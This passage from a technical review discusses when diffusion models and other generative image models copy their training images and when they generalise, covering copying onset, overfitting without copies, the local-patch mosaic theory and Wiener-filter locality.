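| 16 | 0.98 | 0.67 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.94 |

For data with 784 dimensions, the size of an MNIST digit, the models would need 3,136 examples before their leading components began to point towards $u$. By then their outputs would already have an average cosine of 0.94. With a stronger hidden direction, $\beta=4$, the leading components begin to point towards $u$ before the outputs agree closely, at $n=d/16$, where $q$ is only about 0.06.

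Photographs need a different version of $Q$ because their coarse waves have so much more variance than the fine ones that two models agree on the leading component after very few images. Maillard and Goldt therefore break the images down into sine waves, rescale each wave to unit variance and compare the leading eigenvectors of the resulting correlation matrices. On CelebA, this rotated overlap jumped sharply at a certain number of images. When they gave the waves in every portrait random phases, which keeps their strengths but destroys the faces, the rotated overlap stayed near zero. $q$ and the original $Q$ did not change, so two simple models of this kind agree just as well when there are no faces to learn. The rotated overlap also jumped sharply in images generated by diffusion models, both Maillard and Goldt's own and those of Kadkhodaie and colleagues.

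Edges make the problem worse, because two Gaussian models can agree closely even though neither can represent an edge. For patches of 12 by 12 pixels, $q$ reaches 0.97 with about 1,150 examples, far fewer than the roughly 21,000 that the $d^2$ scaling for hidden non-Gaussian directions suggests. Learning from photographs takes fewer examples than this scaling suggests, but two models may still agree closely before either has learned an edge filter. Held-out error has a similar weakness. In Conde Mendes and colleagues' artificial data, the autoencoder with the lowest error missed the hidden structure.

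### When copying begins

Whether a network copies training images also depends on how long it trains. In *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025) trained U-Nets with 4 million weights on 128 to 32,768 greyscale CelebA portraits of 32 by 32 pixels. They generated 10,000 images at each of many points during training, measured quality with the Fréchet inception distance, which compares the statistics of generated and real images, and counted copies with the one-third criterion.

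Image quality stopped improving after about 100,000 training steps, whatever the number of portraits. Copies of the training portraits began to appear only after about 300 steps per portrait, which is 300,000 steps for 1,000 portraits and nearly 10 million for 32,768. Between these two times, the network generates good images that are not copies. By these figures, sets of fewer than about 330 portraits have no such period, because copying begins before quality stops improving.

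Bonnaire and colleagues used the whole training set at every step, so that each image came up equally often whatever the size of the set. The delay before copying was still proportional to the number of images, so larger sets don't delay copying simply by showing each image less often. The researchers attribute the delay to the function that the network has to learn. The ideal denoiser for a large but finite training set differs from the one for the true distribution mainly in fine, irregular detail around individual images, and neural networks learn smooth functions first. Doubling the width of the network halved both the training time needed to generate good images and the time before copying began. Beyond a certain number of images, which depends on the network, the network cannot represent the irregular detail and never copies.

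Held-out error began to rise before the first copies appeared, so comparing errors gives an earlier warning than searching for copies.

In Decelle and Furtlehner's Boltzmann machine, by contrast, whole-image filters appeared first and stroke filters much later. Whole-image filters can therefore be a sign of too little training, unlike copies from a diffusion model, which are a sign of too much.

### Overfitting that leaves no copies

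Garnier-Brun, Biggio and colleagues (2026) found in *Biased Generalization in Diffusion Models* that stopping training at the lowest held-out error does not solve the problem. They trained 15 networks on different sets of 1,024 small greyscale portraits and compared the images that the networks generated from the same noise. The images became more alike early in training, then began to diverge long before the held-out error stopped falling. When the held-out error was lowest, different networks generated visibly different faces, some of which closely resembled a training portrait. The one-third criterion flagged fewer than one sample in a thousand.

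To find out why, they trained a network on artificial sequences of 16 symbols, generated by a tree of rules, for which they could calculate the ideal denoiser. The network learned the short-range rules first, and these came out the same from any training set. With 12,000 sequences, it had enough data to learn everything except the longest-range rules, of which it learned a rough version that depended on the particular sequences in its training set. Even a rough version predicts new sequences better than none, so the held-out error fell while the dependence on the training set grew. With 70,000 sequences, this dependence became negligible.

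Kaiser and Kollmann (2026), in *Beyond Sample Copying*, compared errors on training and held-out photographs separately for each noise strength. They divided the difference between the two mean squared errors by the training error, so a training error of 0.10 and a held-out error of 0.11 give a gap of 0.1. In strong diffusion models for ImageNet and CIFAR, this gap grew with longer training, larger models and smaller training sets, and it was concentrated at intermediate noise. When the noise is very strong, a denoiser can do little better than return the average image, and when it is very weak, returning the input is nearly correct. In both cases the errors on training and held-out images are about the same, so comparing them at one badly chosen noise strength would miss the gap.

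Kaiser and Kollmann also tested the models during image generation. They had the models predict the final result from half-finished images in one step, then compared each prediction with photographs of the same class. With more training, the predictions shifted towards the training photographs relative to held-out ones, but did not become less similar to the held-out ones. The models favoured their training images while still generalising by the usual measures.

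### New images from small neighbourhoods

The best possible denoiser for a finite training set produces only copies, so a diffusion model can generate new images only by falling short of it. Kamb and Ganguli (2024), in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, derived what happens if each pixel may depend only on a small neighbourhood around it. The best denoiser under this restriction is, for pixel $i$,

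$$f(y)_i=\sum_k w_{k,i}\,x_{k,i},\qquad w_{k,i}\propto\exp\!\Big(-\frac{\|y_{\Omega_i}-x_{k,\Omega_i}\|^2}{2\sigma^2}\Big),$$

where $y$ is the noisy image, $x_k$ is the $k$-th training image, $\Omega_i$ is the neighbourhood and the weights add up to 1 over $k$. If the neighbourhood is the whole image, this is the copying denoiser. With small neighbourhoods, distant pixels can follow different training images, and the result is a mosaic of training patches.

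A convolutional network also applies the same filters everywhere, so Kamb and Ganguli derived a second version in which a patch can come from any position in any training image. They proved that each pixel in the finished image equals the central pixel of the training patch that most closely matches the pixel's surroundings.

The simplest example has only two training images, one all black and one all white, and neighbourhoods of 3 by 3 pixels. Each pixel in a finished image is black or white and has the majority colour of its neighbourhood. Vertical stripes at least two pixels wide satisfy this rule. If opposite borders count as adjacent, the two training images can produce about 4.9 million such stripe patterns in an image 32 pixels wide.

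Kamb and Ganguli tested their theory by feeding the same noise to their formula and to trained networks. For a ResNet, a convolutional network whose layers add corrections to their input, the median $r^2$ between the two outputs was 0.94 on MNIST, 0.90 on CIFAR-10 and 0.96 on CelebA. The formula predicted individual images once they had set its neighbourhood size at each noise level to match the trained network. *Towards a Mechanistic Explanation of Diffusion Model Generalization* (2024) similarly reports that averages over training patches were closer to network outputs than the ideal denoiser's were, except under strong noise.

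The mosaic theory also accounts for the three-legged trousers that models trained on pictures of clothes sometimes generate. The formula produces them too. Late in the process, the neighbourhoods are less than about five pixels wide, so one part of the image forms regardless of how many legs there are elsewhere.

On MNIST, the networks produced recognisable digits only because the image borders gave some information about position. When Kamb and Ganguli joined opposite borders, both the formula and the networks produced something more like a texture of strokes. Local patches are apparently enough to make strokes but not to arrange them into a digit.

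The theory works less well for networks with attention layers, which let distant parts of the image influence each other directly. For one such network trained on CIFAR-10, the theory's median $r^2$ was 0.77, compared with 0.48 for the ideal denoiser. The network's images often looked like the formula's mosaic, except that part of the mosaic formed a coherent object.

### Where the neighbourhoods come from

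Kamb and Ganguli attribute the small neighbourhoods to the design of convolutional networks. Lukoianov, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Locality in Image Diffusion Models Emerges from Data Statistics*, argue that they come from correlations between pixels. Their evidence is that the best linear denoiser, which has no convolutions, is local in much the same way as deep networks. This denoiser, the Wiener filter, multiplies the noisy image by

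$$W=U\,\mathrm{diag}\!\Big(\frac{\lambda_j}{\lambda_j+\sigma^2}\Big)U^\top,$$

where the columns of $U$ are the principal components and $\lambda_j$ are their variances.

In the ring of four pixels from the theory of natural images, the components have variances of 2.25, 0.75, 0.75 and 0.25. With a noise variance of 0.25, the denoised value of a pixel is 0.725 times its noisy value, plus 0.1 times each neighbour, minus 0.025 times the pixel opposite. With a noise variance of 2.25, the corresponding weights are 0.275, 0.1 and +0.025. Each neighbour's weight rises from 14% to 36% of the pixel's own, so the neighbourhood widens as the noise gets stronger, which Kamb and Ganguli also found in trained networks.

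Lukoianov and colleagues also report that specialised datasets gave very different patterns, which resembled principal components of the data. They then built a denoiser that uses the training images directly. *Filtered Posterior Mean Collections* (2026) explains that this denoiser takes a weighted average of the training images for every pixel, as Kamb and Ganguli's does, but uses the Wiener filter to choose which input pixels to use. It matched a deep network better than earlier handcrafted denoisers did.

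The design of the network also matters. Kadkhodaie and colleagues shuffled the pixels of 100,000 portraits, using the same rearrangement for each. This kept all the correlations but moved them to different positions, so the best possible denoiser does equally well on shuffled and ordinary portraits. Their network did much worse on the shuffled ones. Convolution helps when the correlated pixels are neighbours, and in photographs they usually are. A sparse coding model or Boltzmann machine whose units connect to every pixel would do just as well on the shuffled portraits, so its local filters are better evidence about the images than a convolutional network's.

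Kadkhodaie and colleagues also examined what their network does to a noisy face. Near a given input, the output is a sum of patterns, the eigenvectors of the Jacobian, each multiplied by its dot product with the input and by its eigenvalue. The network keeps patterns with eigenvalues close to 1 and removes those with eigenvalues close to 0. The patterns were waves that ran along the contours of the face and filled its smooth regions, and they changed with every input.

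The waves come partly from the network. Kadkhodaie and colleagues trained a network on pictures of discs that vary in only five ways. Five patterns would have been enough, but the network also kept waves along the edge of the disc and in the background, which made its denoising worse. *On the Anisotropy of Score-Based Generative Models* (2025) also gives evidence of this preference for waves in convolutional U-Nets, but finds that transformers, which rely on attention, do not appear to have it.

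### Filters and outputs together

Evidence from filters and evidence from outputs agree best in small networks. Zhang and colleagues' denoisers that had copies of training images in their filters also produced copies as outputs. Tubiana and Monasson's Boltzmann machine learned stroke filters and generated new digits.

Inspecting a model's filters and testing its outputs can lead to different conclusions, as with the Wiener filter. A network with one linear hidden layer can implement it using the principal components as its filters, and for photographs these are waves that fill the whole patch. Inspecting only the filters would miss that each output pixel depends mostly on nearby input pixels. This local dependence requires only correlations between pairs of pixels, whereas the local hidden filters in sparse coding reflect structure beyond those correlations. Measuring which input pixels affect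 an output pixel therefore cannot replace inspecting the filters when testing whether a model has learned edges.

Mosaics, which a diffusion model assembles from patches of training digits, are harder to classify. They pass the nearest-neighbour test because each whole digit is new, and they could be much the same as the outputs of a model with stroke filters. Training two models on separate sets helps, because their mosaics will differ if they are made from rare patches but not if they are made from patches that occur in thousands of digits.

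Two models can agree in their outputs even if their filters do not match, because the order of the hidden units is arbitrary and, as Harsh and colleagues found, the position of a local filter can depend on the random start. Comparing outputs avoids having to pair up the filters. For stroke models, one could train two Boltzmann machines on 30,000 MNIST digits each and compare the probabilities they assign to the same test digits (up to a constant, since the exact probabilities are hard to compute). Agreement would be good evidence that neither machine depends on its own training digits, but given Maillard and Goldt's results, both could still have failed to learn some of the structure. The filters could then show whether both machines had learned strokes.
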